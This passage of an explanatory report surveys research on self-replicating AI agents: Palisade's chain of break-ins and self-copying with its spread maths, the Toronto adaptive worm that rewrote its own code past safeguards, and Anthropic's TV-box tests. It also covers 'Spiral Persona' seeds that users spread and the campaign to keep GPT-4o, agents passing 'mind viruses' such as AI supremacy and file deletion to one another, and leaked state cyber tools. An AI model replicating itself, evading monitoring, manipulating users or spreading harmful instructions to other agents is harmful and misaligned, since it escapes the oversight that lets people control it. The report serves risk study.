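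One demonstration used the smaller Qwen3.6-27B and four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave the agent on the first machine one instruction. It broke into the second machine, installed a copy of itself and passed the instruction on, and its copies did the same on the third and fourth machines. Nobody intervened, and the website on each target machine had a different flaw. The three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, or about 54 minutes each, and the researchers then stopped the experiment.

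A single chain proves that this is possible, but not that it is reliable. If each step worked a third of the time, as in the tests on the first website, only about one chain in 27 would complete all three steps.

Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, quotes a warning that the world is approaching the point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". The chain is some way short of that, since every machine in it belonged to the experiment and had a flaw for the AI to exploit. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at HIM Business School, called the system "more a worm with a planner attached". That description is fair but not reassuring, because the planner lets the worm use a different flaw on each machine, whereas WannaCry and NotPetya,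 the destructive worms of 2017, had a fixed set of attacks that a software update could block.

### How fast the copies could multiply

Palisade also published a simulator of how such a worm might spread in the worst case, according to The Decoder. The growth calculation below is a reconstruction with round numbers, and the simulator may work differently.

Suppose every copy makes one attempt to replicate in each round, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. One copy becomes 1 + *p* copies on average after one round, and (1 + *p*)^*n* after *n* rounds. In Palisade's tests, a replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If a round lasts 45 minutes, 16 rounds fit into 12 hours.

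| Chance of success per round | Where the figure comes from | Average number of copies after 16 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 13,000 |
| 33% | Qwen3.6-27B | About 96 |
| 6% | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on the third website | About 2.5 |
| 0.81% | Claude Opus 4.6, if one attempt in 100 meets a suitable machine | About 1.14 |

No worm in these tests could have kept spreading at the 81 percent success rate in the first row, because Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen, which would have carried out the next round at its own success rate. The copies could sustain 81 percent only by sending every request back to Claude, and Anthropic could then cut them all off. An open-weight model as good as Opus 4.6 would remove that obstacle. Open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by months, so one this good may already exist, but the largest need far more hardware than most victims own.

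In the last row, the agent is just as skilled and only its surroundings differ. If 99 attempts in 100 meet a machine that is secure, or too weak to run the model, the worm barely grows in half a day. The formula (1 + *p*)^*n* still gives a very large number after a month of such rounds, because it grows without limit whenever *p* is above zero. In practice, the easy targets run out and owners start cleaning their infected machines.

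### The Toronto worm

A month after Palisade's paper, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) described a worm that had to find its own way around a network. The researchers, from the University of Toronto and other institutions, built a simulated company network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. In each of 15 runs, they started the worm on one machine, as if an attacker had already taken it over, told it nothing about the others, and let it run for seven days.

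On average it took full control of 23.1 machines and installed a running copy of itself on 20.4. In some runs it reached seven generations, with each copy making the next.

The worm used a single, unaltered open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one high-end GPU. Models of that size tend to forget what they have found and repeat attacks that have already failed. The harness compensated by splitting the work into stages, recording failures and supplying technical information when the model needed it. The worm still gained full control in only 44 percent of attempts, although it identified the right flaw in 82 percent. Most of its failed break-ins came from mistakes in attack code it had written. These failures mattered less because another copy could always try the same machine again.

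The worm also exploited flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended. The researchers added three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026 and let the worm read published information about those flaws. It gained full control of the machine in 41 of 67 attempts. A worm like this could start using a flaw within days of its disclosure, as the PaperCut attackers did, and an organisation that was slow to install one update would be exposed to every copy of the worm.

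The worm's growth was very different from that of the 13,000 copies in the table. The number of infected machines rose roughly linearly at first, then levelled off as only machines that were hard to infect remained. The worm took a week to infect about 20 machines on a network where every machine had at least one planted flaw.

### Why each further infection costs almost nothing

An attacker who uses an agent normally pays a provider for its reasoning or rents processors to run it. Air and colleagues give a price of $1 to $2 an hour for a GPU that can run one of the smaller Qwen models, so renting a hundred would cost $2,400 to $4,800 a day.

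The Toronto worm instead uses the processors of the machines it infects. If a machine has a suitable GPU, the worm installs the model and runs it there. Copies on machines without one, such as cameras or old servers, send their queries to an infected machine that has a GPU. The victims pay for the electricity and hardware, so the attacker's costs stay the same however far the worm spreads. No provider sees the queries, and losing one machine doesn't stop the other copies, because they can send their queries elsewhere.

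In the main experiment, the worm launched extra copies of itself when it captured one of the five machines that stood for GPU servers, but it didn't install a model on them. Guan and colleagues had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several simulated companies at once, so all the copies used a shared pool of GPUs for their reasoning. The researchers tested installation separately on machines with real GPUs, and the worm installed the model, started it and launched a new copy in 68.8 percent of 32 attempts. They accept that the shared pool may have made the worm spread faster than it would from a single GPU.

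The test also favored the worm by including a far higher share of GPU machines than most real offices have. Five of the company's 33 machines, or 15 percent, counted as having a suitable GPU. In a company with none, each copy would depend on GPUs the worm had captured elsewhere and could not plan anything if a firewall blocked the connection.

Several times, the worm rewrote its own code after an attack or an attempt to copy itself failed, so the researchers couldn't trust any safeguard it could reach. To prevent an escape, they kept the controls outside the simulated machines, blocked outgoing traffic and gave the worm a stored collection of software packages in place of the real internet. They also left out features that would have helped it hide.

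### Anthropic and the television boxes

The Palisade and Toronto agents both needed access to expensive GPUs. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published a report by William Zhou and Daniel Freeman on whether a worm could use cheap household devices instead. A month earlier, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that within a year AI might hijack "the entire internet" with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked devices), according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026).

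Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes a test in which Anthropic set up eight simulated Android devices with an unprotected maintenance connection, through which anyone could take control. An attack run by GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, spread from one device to the next and started a model on all eight in four of five trials, and on seven in the other. The model it installed was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it stayed on a separate server throughout and did not copy itself, although some coverage gave that impression. None of the other open-weight models could complete the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

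Anthropic tested the remaining parts of such a worm one by one. Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on many ordinary computers, started a model on eight of nine kinds of hardware. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that its success rate rose from 45 percent to between 61 and 84 percent when each generation passed notes to the next.

The researchers also split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so an agent that wrote 500 tokens per step would take more than 20 minutes for each step. This setup is presumably fragile too, because one family unplugging its box could interrupt all the others.

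Anthropic says the smallest model that can carry out the whole sequence is still too large to run on cheap devices. It projected that this could change by the end of 2026 if small models kept improving at their past rate. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) notes that Anthropic calls the network test an upper bound on real-world success because the break-in was trivial.

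Vulnerable television boxes are common. An ordinary botnet called Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, mostly Android television boxes, some of which left the factory with the maintenance connection open. According to Centrum.cz, Anthropic estimated that a fleet of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of the model but would have the combined computing power of at most about 40 Nvidia H100 GPUs. At the prices given by Air and colleagues, anyone could rent that many GPUs for $100 to $160 an hour. A backer who wanted computing power would therefore have little reason to spend months infecting television boxes. The attraction would be a network that nobody could switch off from one place.

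Experts quoted in the Otago Daily Times article *Anthropic warns AI models may soon self-replicate* disagreed about how worried to be. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the report had a hint of "vendor exaggeration" and that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, found it worrying that a worm could improvise ways into new devices, even under controlled conditions. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology treated the report as a hypothetical worth considering, though nobody yet knows how likely it is.

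Martin is right about what Anthropic demonstrated, because no device in the tests both held a capable model and used it to spread. Anthropic also sells closed models, and its warning concerned open-weight ones that compete with them. But what protects these devices today is the limited capability of small models, and Palisade's results suggest that small models can improve quickly. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never produced a working copy, while its successor of the same size, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, did so in 13 percent of the runs it didn't refuse.

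### Large files and long transfers

Outside a laboratory, a worm that carries its own model has to move a very large file. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B takes up about 119 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 16 minutes at a steady gigabit per second, which a data centre can easily provide. It takes more than two and a half hours over an office connection that can send 100 megabits per second, and about 13 hours from a home that can send 20. Ordinary computer worms are small enough to cross any of these connections almost at once.

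A new copy doesn't always have to receive the weights from an old one. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, the agent worked out that the model was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face, although nobody had suggested this. Claude Opus 4.6 did so most often. Downloading lets the worm avoid its slowest connections, but it also makes the worm rely on a company that could interfere. Hugging Face might in principle block suspicious downloads, though it would struggle to identify a few thousand among the millions that its most popular models receive.

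Smaller models also reduce the problem. At one byte per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model would take up 27 gigabytes, less than a quarter of the size of the larger model's file. It was also better at replicating than the larger model in Palisade's tests.

### Too few suitable machines

Air and colleagues think the main obstacle for such a worm would be finding servers that are reachable over the internet and have both a powerful enough GPU and a flaw the model can exploit. They skipped this search in their experiment by giving the agent an address. The Toronto worm did search, but only in a small network where every machine was vulnerable.

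Guan and colleagues note that manufacturers have shipped millions of GPUs in the classes they used. Most of these are presumably in data centres with professional security staff, so the number sold is a poor guide to how many a worm could reach. The 175,000 openly accessible Ollama servers that SentinelLabs and Censys found early in 2026 are better evidence that some owners of AI hardware are careless. But being able to send questions to a model doesn't give an intruder control of the machine, and many of those servers probably run models too small to be much use to a worm.

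This shortage is likely to ease, because more organisations are buying GPUs and models need less and less hardware to reach a given level of skill. According to Air and colleagues, the two smaller Qwen models from their 2026 tests can already run on a top consumer graphics card. A worm that could use gaming computers would have far more potential hosts than one that needs data-centre equipment, although home connections would slow its transfers.

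### Whether anyone would notice

A worm of this kind is noticeable because it scans the network, moves very large files, starts a model on a machine that wasn't running one, and then keeps the GPU busy. Critics can fairly say that nobody was watching for any of this in the laboratory tests. Palisade's websites had no firewalls or intrusion alarms, and the Toronto company had no software that detects or blocks attacks on individual machines.

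Air and colleagues reply that detection would be hard. Their agents transferred the weights in several ways and set up each new machine differently, so defenders couldn't look for one fixed pattern. Organisations with powerful GPUs also routinely move large models around, so a 119-gigabyte transfer would stand out less there than at a dentist's office, which is unlikely to have the hardware the worm needs. They also cite a 2024 Mandiant estimate that companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, while their agents needed at most an hour to make a copy. That comparison is a little unfair, since a worm that doubled every few hours would set off far more alarms than a single intruder, and one alert organisation could warn the others.

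The growth formula also gives the amount of cleaning needed to stop the worm. If defenders remove a share *q* of all copies in every round, the number of copies changes by a factor of (1 + *p*)(1 − *q*) per round, so the worm shrinks if *q* is greater than *p*/(1 + *p*). Defenders would have to remove 45 percent of copies every 45 minutes to contain a worm with Claude Opus 4.6's 81 percent success rate, which would be nearly impossible by hand. At Qwen3.6-27B's 33 percent, they would have to remove 25 percent. Making suitable machines rarer would reduce the cleaning needed. If only one attempt in 100 met a suitable machine, removing less than 1 percent of copies per round would be enough.

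Internet providers may be the most useful defenders of household devices. Mirai, a 2016 botnet, infected cameras and other devices whose owners had never changed the default password. La Nouvelle Tribune, citing Anthropic's study, reports that 92 percent of infections were gone within 14 days when providers quarantined infected customers, compared with 74 percent when nobody told the customers. A worm that takes days to set itself up on a new device would give providers more time to quarantine it. Anthropic estimates that getting the model running took 28 to 51 hours for the smaller of its two models and 71 to 150 hours for the larger.

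### Who might release one

The known backers of these worms are researchers who wanted to measure the danger. For now, a worm would probably need a human backer, because models seldom try to replicate without a prompt. Air and colleagues cite findings from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. Models' success rate on the institute's replication tasks rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, but the institute saw no model attempt replication spontaneously.

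Air and colleagues expect both criminals and state-aligned groups to be interested in worms. A worm could help them collect intelligence or evade sanctions, and it could stay in a network by reinfecting machines as defenders cleaned them. But a worm doesn't suit most of these people well. A spy wants access to particular networks and would rather not be noticed in thousands of others. A thief can already make money with an agent that stays on the thief's own server, as Skynet's did, and can change its instructions at any time. Neither gains much from copies that keep attacking after their owner wants them to stop. This wouldn't deter someone who wants destruction for its own sake, and it might not deter a government that wanted to cripple an enemy's computers during a war.

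Such a backer could start with existing tools. Every Qwen model that completed Palisade's test is free to download, as are the harnesses that ran them, and Palisade also published its experiment's code and prompts. The Toronto team withheld its worm and the more useful details of its method, and is working with the university on a way to give vetted researchers access. This caution seems justified, because most of the worm's advantage came from its harness, and a developer can do little once other people have copied a harness, as ARTEX showed.

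Meanwhile, AI companies have given self-replication a smaller role in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy once treated it as a reason to require stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer does. OpenAI moved it to a research category that can't hold back a release. These rules cover only the companies' own models, so they would do little about a worm that used Qwen. But they affect how closely the companies test for abilities that open-weight models may have a few months later.

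A backer could also avoid the problems of file size and scarce GPUs by having an agent copy itself without its model weights. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that an OpenClaw agent is defined by text files of about 50 kilobytes. The weights that Palisade's agents moved were more than two million times larger. An agent that copied only its text files could move to a new machine in well under a second, and the machine wouldn't need a GPU. The copy would still need a model to run on, and someone would have to pay for that model, steal access to it or offer it willingly.

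## AI personas that their users help to spread

In 2025, many ChatGPT users willingly helped to spread chatbot personas, the characters that a model keeps up over many conversations. These users believed that a conscious being had emerged in their chats, and they posted texts online that other people could use to bring one out in their own chats. Most of the personas were not hostile, but the users' behavior showed that some people will spread an AI for its own sake, which until then had been mostly a prediction.

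### How a persona arose and spread

The main account is Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025. Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, and found a recurring pattern. A user who had been talking to ChatGPT a great deal announced that it had "awakened", then introduced the persona on Reddit with a long statement that the model had written. Over the next weeks, the user came to post about little else, until the model was writing almost every comment. Lopez calls the characters "Spiral Personas" because spirals came up so often in these texts.

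Almost all of these personas began with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's most used model. OpenAI had released it in May 2024, but Lopez found hardly any cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. Lopez mainly suspects that an update on 27 March caused the rise. Users also credited a change on 10 April that let ChatGPT remember earlier chats. The excessively flattering version that OpenAI withdrew came out in late April, too late to have started the rise.

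The users posted two main kinds of text. "Seeds" are short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half worked. "Spores" are fuller records of a particular persona, which let its user restart it in a new chat or on another company's model. Most people made spores for themselves, but some distributed them widely.

Users also founded forums, campaigned for AI rights and published essays, often hoping that companies would train future models on them. In one exchange, two users passed messages between their chatbots in an encoding that people can't read without a decoder. Lopez decoded the messages and found commitments to non-violence and preserving life. Some personas produced plans for replacing human civilisation, which Lopez considers very silly and not seriously meant to work.

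### How strong the evidence is

Lopez had recorded 115 cases and guessed the total was somewhere between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. The guess could be badly wrong because the sample includes only people who posted publicly, mostly in forums devoted to the subject, and probably over-represents the most devoted users. Lopez thought heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism were the strongest predictors, but had no comparison group to test this. Lopez interviewed no users and found few full transcripts, so it is often unclear whether the chatbot or the user first steered a conversation towards awakening.

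Lopez calls most of the personas parasitic because they got users to spread them while reinforcing those users' false beliefs. Some people were harmed. One commenter described going from April to late June with little food or sleep, and breaking an arm without feeling pain. Other readers recognised this as mania. But nobody had directed the chatbot to harm its user, and when Lopez did see a malicious persona, the user seemed to have pushed it to be malicious.

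The blogger nostalgebraist objected to the comparison with parasites, arguing that anyone who believed a conscious being was in trouble, and that posting strange text would help it, might well post the text. In nostalgebraist's view, Lopez's account is like a description of Christianity as a text that infects its readers, with no mention of what Christians believe. Lopez replied that the users' good intentions don't settle the matter, since an ant infected by a mind-altering fungus might feel happy about it too.

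Nostalgebraist's explanation is the more worrying one because it means people could shelter a hostile AI system out of a sincere mistake and a wish to help, without being ill or manipulated.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Users complained that the new model was "sterile", and some grieved for GPT-4o as if they had lost a friend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued GPT-4o's qualities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down*. Within days, OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers.

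That was the campaign's only victory, according to ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese history of the movement. In September 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT was moving emotional conversations from GPT-4o to another model without telling them. They petitioned against the practice, but OpenAI defended it as a safety measure and continued it.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back partly because some subscribers needed more time to move their work elsewhere. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Campaigners responded that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users couldn't select GPT-4o at all. Lopez cites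 a figure of 190 million daily users in 2025, of which 0.1 percent would be about 190,000 people.

The campaigners' *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called GPT-4o's retirement the "unethical liquidation of a sophisticated cognitive asset". According to TechRadar's *I'm grieving* (2026), their main petition had almost 21,000 signatures soon after the switch-off. It had 23,930 by October. On 28 February, about thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes. Others tried to build replacements, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

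The demands shrank over time. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights, or at least promise not to delete them. ITHome reported in October that OpenAI had not replied. Developers who build software on OpenAI's models could still use GPT-4o, but that access will end on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

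Many of these people were ordinary customers complaining about the loss of a product they used. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts from the campaign, found attachment to GPT-4o in 402 of them (27 percent). Other users had built their working routines around the model and resented losing it without notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified 11 percent of a larger set of about 57,400 posts as being about collective action.

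*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that tuning a model to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The model doesn't have to plan anything for this to happen. A company that trains a model to be liked will also unintentionally create supporters who defend it. GPT-4o's supporters delayed its removal from ChatGPT by about six months, but they couldn't do more because only OpenAI had the weights. If OpenAI published them, supporters or anyone else could keep GPT-4o running indefinitely, for any purpose.

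### How copying text differs from copying weights

A seed fits into a forum post, unlike a large model's weights. Copying it takes no skill or special hardware, and anyone can try it on whatever chatbot they already use. The person who posts it doesn't have to break into anything, because the readers start the copies themselves.

The text contains only part of the persona, and the model's training supplies the rest. A commenter on Lopez's post compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. A prion passes on very little information, because the other proteins could already misfold. A seed may likewise only trigger something that GPT-4o was already prone to do. If so, a provider can disable every copy of the persona on its service by retraining the model, but no company can retrain weights on other people's machines.

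OpenAI did roughly this, according to *Persona self replication experiment*, a LessWrong post from April 2026. The company first trained its models not to support awakened personas, then moved suspicious conversations to a different model, and then removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The seeds are still online. Some users pasted their old conversations into other companies' chatbots, but the results were usually a poor likeness. The commenter who had broken an arm did claim to have revived the same persona on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, though a user who badly wants to recognise an old friend will judge the likeness leniently.

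The experiment tested whether fine-tuning (further training on example conversations) would transfer a persona more faithfully. The researchers took a persona from Reddit and trained a version of GPT-4o to support it. They asked this version what a copy of the persona should preserve, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn the answers into a plan for 50 example conversations. Then they trained an ordinary GPT-4o on those conversations.

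Before training, GPT-4o rated the persona 1.08 points lower than six other descriptions of its identity, on a scale from −2 to +2. Afterwards it rated the persona 1.38 points higher. The same conversations had much less effect on Meta's Llama, which moved from 0.25 to 0.42. In a second test, the original persona saw pairs of answers, one its own and one from the new GPT-4o copy, and had to pick its own. It was right 29 times out of 50, close to the 25 expected from guessing.

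The copy had also received the persona's original written instructions, which makes that result less impressive. When the copy lacked them, the original was right 49 times out of 50. Fine-tuning had changed which identity the model preferred, but the recognisable character came mostly from those instructions. The researchers had also designed the whole procedure, so the persona was far from copying itself.

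*Persona Parasitology* applies ideas from the study of parasites to the 2025 wave, and it also treats the text as more important than the character. A text spreads if it gets people to pass it on, whether the persona it produces is kind or cruel, so a friendly persona doesn't prove that the text is harmless. The essay predicts that texts that rely on a long private relationship will harm their users less than texts that rely on frequent posting, because the user has to stay well for the relationship to last. It proposed checking in late 2026 whether distinct strains had developed. That is now a poor test, because the wave lost its main host when GPT-4o was removed in February.

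### Agents that copy their own text files

An agent with a command line might be able to copy itself, which a persona in a chat window can't do. *Personality self-replicators* gives an example in which a user tells her OpenClaw agent to make a copy of itself and goes to bed. The agent uses her cloud account to rent a server, downloads the free OpenClaw software, adds its own text files and starts the copy. Both agents then send their requests to a model that a company runs.

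This becomes a problem if the agents keep copying themselves after their owner stops monitoring them. Each copy can edit its own files, and edits that help an agent survive will become more common. One commenter expected such agents to favour many copies with little money over a few well-funded ones. An agent with enough money for 500 million tokens could give it all to one copy or divide it among 100. If it divided the money and a thief emptied one copy's account, the other 99 would keep running.

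The essay compares the agents' likely damage to that of computer viruses, which are costly but don't threaten civilisation. It also lists several ways to stop the agents: hosting companies can shut down their servers, model providers can refuse their requests, payment companies can cut off their money, and defenders can exploit security flaws in their software. People may undermine these measures by helping the agents for money, out of ideology, or because an agent persuaded them. As an example of ideology, the essay describes a young entrepreneur who was building self-replicating agents, apparently because the idea seemed exciting.

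In March 2026, commenters objected that only the most expensive models could run such an agent well, that an agent would struggle to earn enough to pay for one, and that sign-up pages with tests for bots would block it. One commenter who used OpenClaw for research found that the agent constantly asked for permission and rarely acted on its own initiative. The essay's author accepted some of these objections and put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20 percent.

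The objection about money has weakened the most. By autumn, ARTEX agents were running on paid models with keys they had stolen, and open-weight models had become good enough for some attacks. Installing a copy and keeping it running may be harder than paying for it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in the third quarter of 2025 that models were better at obtaining money and processors than at those later steps, although Palisade's tests suggest that they have since improved. The objection about passive agents remains stronger, but it applies only to agents that nobody has told to spread, and a backer can give that instruction.

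### Ideas that pass between agents

People carried the personas of 2025 from one chatbot to another. In *Mind Viruses* (August 2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues tested whether ideas could also spread directly between agents. They defined a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads an agent to pass it on.

The first test used six agents working on a shared programming project. The researchers instructed one agent to hold a belief and spread it, and allowed it only to send messages. The beliefs included a love of whales, concern for the welfare of AI, the supremacy of one country, and the supremacy of AI over people. A language model rewrote the instructions over many rounds to find wording that spread well. An agent counted as infected only if, at the end, its own memory file clearly promoted the belief.

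The benign beliefs spread among most of the models. The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. All the beliefs spread poorly when they had to pass through a go-between to reach the rest of the group.

Agents that adopted AI supremacy seldom did anything seriously harmful. In one of 20 trials with Gemini 3 Flash, an agent went as far as sending commands to the cloud system it was running on. Agents more often wrote small programs to preserve or spread the message, and quite commonly discussed converting or "purging" colleagues who hadn't adopted it. None of this caused damage outside the test.

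In the second test, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost all memory of the meeting except what they had saved in files. The researchers used some messages that promoted a belief and others that asked for a specific act. The table gives average results for the messages that asked for an act.

| Where the sender kept the message | Receiver infected | Sender failed to pass it on | Receiver didn't accept it |
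|---|---|---|---|
| In its instructions, placed there by the researchers | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| In its instructions, after catching it from another agent | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| In some other file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

If each meeting infects the receiver with probability *p*, the message keeps spreading when each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* new agents. That threshold is about two agents at 55 percent and about six at 17 percent, so an agent that can edit its own standing instructions spreads a message much more easily than one that can only save it elsewhere.

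The four harmful acts requested in this test ranged from saving a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting a user's files, and the researchers found versions of all four that spread on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Agents seem to be more dangerous when a message names an act and presents it as useful than when they have to work out how to act on a belief. A message meant to steal secrets had some success on Gemini 3 Flash but failed completely on Claude Haiku 4.5.

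Beliefs also tended to change as agents retold them. One message about American dominance became a remark about the agents' dependence on a common type of processor and operating system. Messages lasted longer when they included instructions to copy them word for word.

A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune to them, and some warned agents persuaded the sender to delete the message. Agents with work to do often forgot to pass the message on. The method also failed on an imitation of Moltbook, a social network for agents, except when the researchers added a conventional computer virus. On the real Moltbook, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread such ideas, but none was very successful. They call the current risk real but limited, because an attacker could usually reach more agents by flooding a site with posts.

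Many of the evolved messages resembled the writing of the Spiral Personas, with the same themes of resonance, echoes and consciousness. This style came mainly from the model that wrote the messages, since its first drafts already used most of these themes about as often as the versions that spread best. The personas of 2025 may likewise have sounded alike because models associate these themes with spreading an idea, rather than because a single persona reached thousands of people.

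### Who would side with a hostile AI

Some people might help a hostile AI system because they share its goal, and others because they are so attached to the AI that they would help it whatever its goal was. The second group could be harder to spot in advance, since they may have no extreme political views and no quarrel with the AI's victims.

In 2023, the UK Government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* described one way a future AI might come to reduce human control: a bad actor could give it a goal such as self-preservation. The paper mentions terrorism and the belief that advanced AI systems are humanity's "natural successors" as possible motives. Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control* called people with this belief "AI sympathizers" and judged the scenario highly unlikely with the technology of the time. It also cited the linguist Emily Bender's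 view that such warnings are irresponsible because they draw attention away from harms already happening.

People who welcome AI successors may still want the change to be slow and peaceful, and admiring a wiser successor doesn't give them a reason to help a program that steals passwords. As with apocalyptic cults, the dangerous believers would be those who feel obliged to cause the change themselves.

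There is good evidence that people hold such beliefs and that people will work to keep an AI running, but hardly any that someone has helped an AI attack others for the AI's sake. None of the known operators in the espionage and criminal cases seems to have had that motive. The takeover plans that Lopez found were fantasies. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an essay written with AI help, mentions death threats, in the model's own words, that users sent to OpenAI employees. That would be the closest case, but a passing mention in an essay is weak evidence. The organised campaign for GPT-4o relied on petitions and a vigil, and its members asked OpenAI for the weights instead of trying to steal them.

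Most of these people would probably refuse to help with an attack if they recognised it as one, so the greater danger is that they would help unknowingly. Someone who thinks they are rescuing a suffering being might give an agent a server, a payment card or access to an account, and never check what it does with them. If the agent used an open-weight model, no provider could end the arrangement by withdrawing the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and investigators would have to find each helper separately.

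## Leaked state hacking tools and autonomous military cyber agents

A government can also let others get a hostile system by losing control of it. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Within eleven weeks, two worms that used one of those tools had done billions of dollars of damage around the world. The tools contained no AI, but armies now want AI agents that can attack networks by themselves, and those could leak too.

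### How an NSA tool became two worms

The tool was EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows that let an attacker take over other computers on a network. The NSA knew about the flaw for several years and didn't tell Microsoft, because it wanted to keep using the exploit. IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, which draws on a Washington Post story, reports that the agency spied with EternalBlue for five years. One former NSA employee told the Post that if a target turned the exploit against the United States, the entire Defense Department would be vulnerable.

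Microsoft fixed the flaw a month before the leak. At that point, the Shadow Brokers had shown only screenshots of a list of codenamed files. Russo, writing for Indiana University, infers that the NSA had realised what it had lost and warned Microsoft. IBTimes UK reports that the agency told Microsoft but not the public.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft released a patch for the flaw | 0 |
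| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry began to spread | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya began to spread | 105 |

A private warning led Microsoft to fix the flaw, but it gave users little reason to install the patch quickly. On the day of the leak, *ETERNALBLUE* (Ullrich, 2017) noted that Microsoft's March bulletin listed the flaws as not used in exploits and credited nobody with reporting them. Fortune (2017) quoted a widely read Twitter account as saying that the leaked tools still worked on some security researchers' test machines because they hadn't installed the patch. Ullrich's organisation left its public alert level at green because a patch was available.

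Four weeks later, WannaCry infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries, according to Virus Bulletin's *EternalBlue* (2018). It encrypted their files and demanded $300 to $600 in Bitcoin for each machine. The main suspect is the Lazarus Group, a hacking group linked to North Korea.

NotPetya began in Ukraine, where it disrupted ministries, banks, newspapers and electricity firms. It then spread to other countries, including France, Germany, the United States, Australia and Russia, which Ukrainian authorities and the CIA blame for the attack. One of the ways the worm spread was through EternalBlue. The patch against EternalBlue had been available for 105 days, and WannaCry had been in the news for 46 days.

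*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) cites more than $14 billion in combined damage from the WannaCry and NotPetya worms. NotPetya probably caused most of it, since estimates for WannaCry go up to about $4 billion.

EternalBlue went from the NSA to the Shadow Brokers, and then to anyone who wanted it, including hackers who probably worked for two of America's adversaries. The NSA had already done the difficult work of finding the flaw and writing a reliable exploit, so later users didn't have to. The NSA had used EternalBlue against chosen targets, but the later users built it into worms that hit hospitals and companies with no part in any conflict.

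### What a military cyber agent would do

Dubber and Lazar, of the Australian National University, worry about a leak of something more capable, which they call a military AI cyber agent, or MAICA. This is a fully autonomous AI agent that plans and carries out cyber operations for a state. In the system they imagine, the government supplies only an aim, and an "operations module" directs specialised models and ordinary programs that gather information, look for flaws and write code.

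In the paper's example, the aim is to disrupt another country's election. The agent breaks into the election commission's network and learns from stolen documents that the commission prints its voter lists a week before the vote. It wipes the digital lists and their backups the day before printing.

When Dubber and Lazar wrote in 2025, AI tools could handle each stage of a cyberattack except the last, in which the attacker decides what to do with the access. They knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a full military AI cyber agent (MAICA). The Taiwan intrusion of 2026 came closer to one for espionage. For sabotage, the closest case is JADEPUFFER, whose agent encrypted a working database, but a person had chosen the victim.

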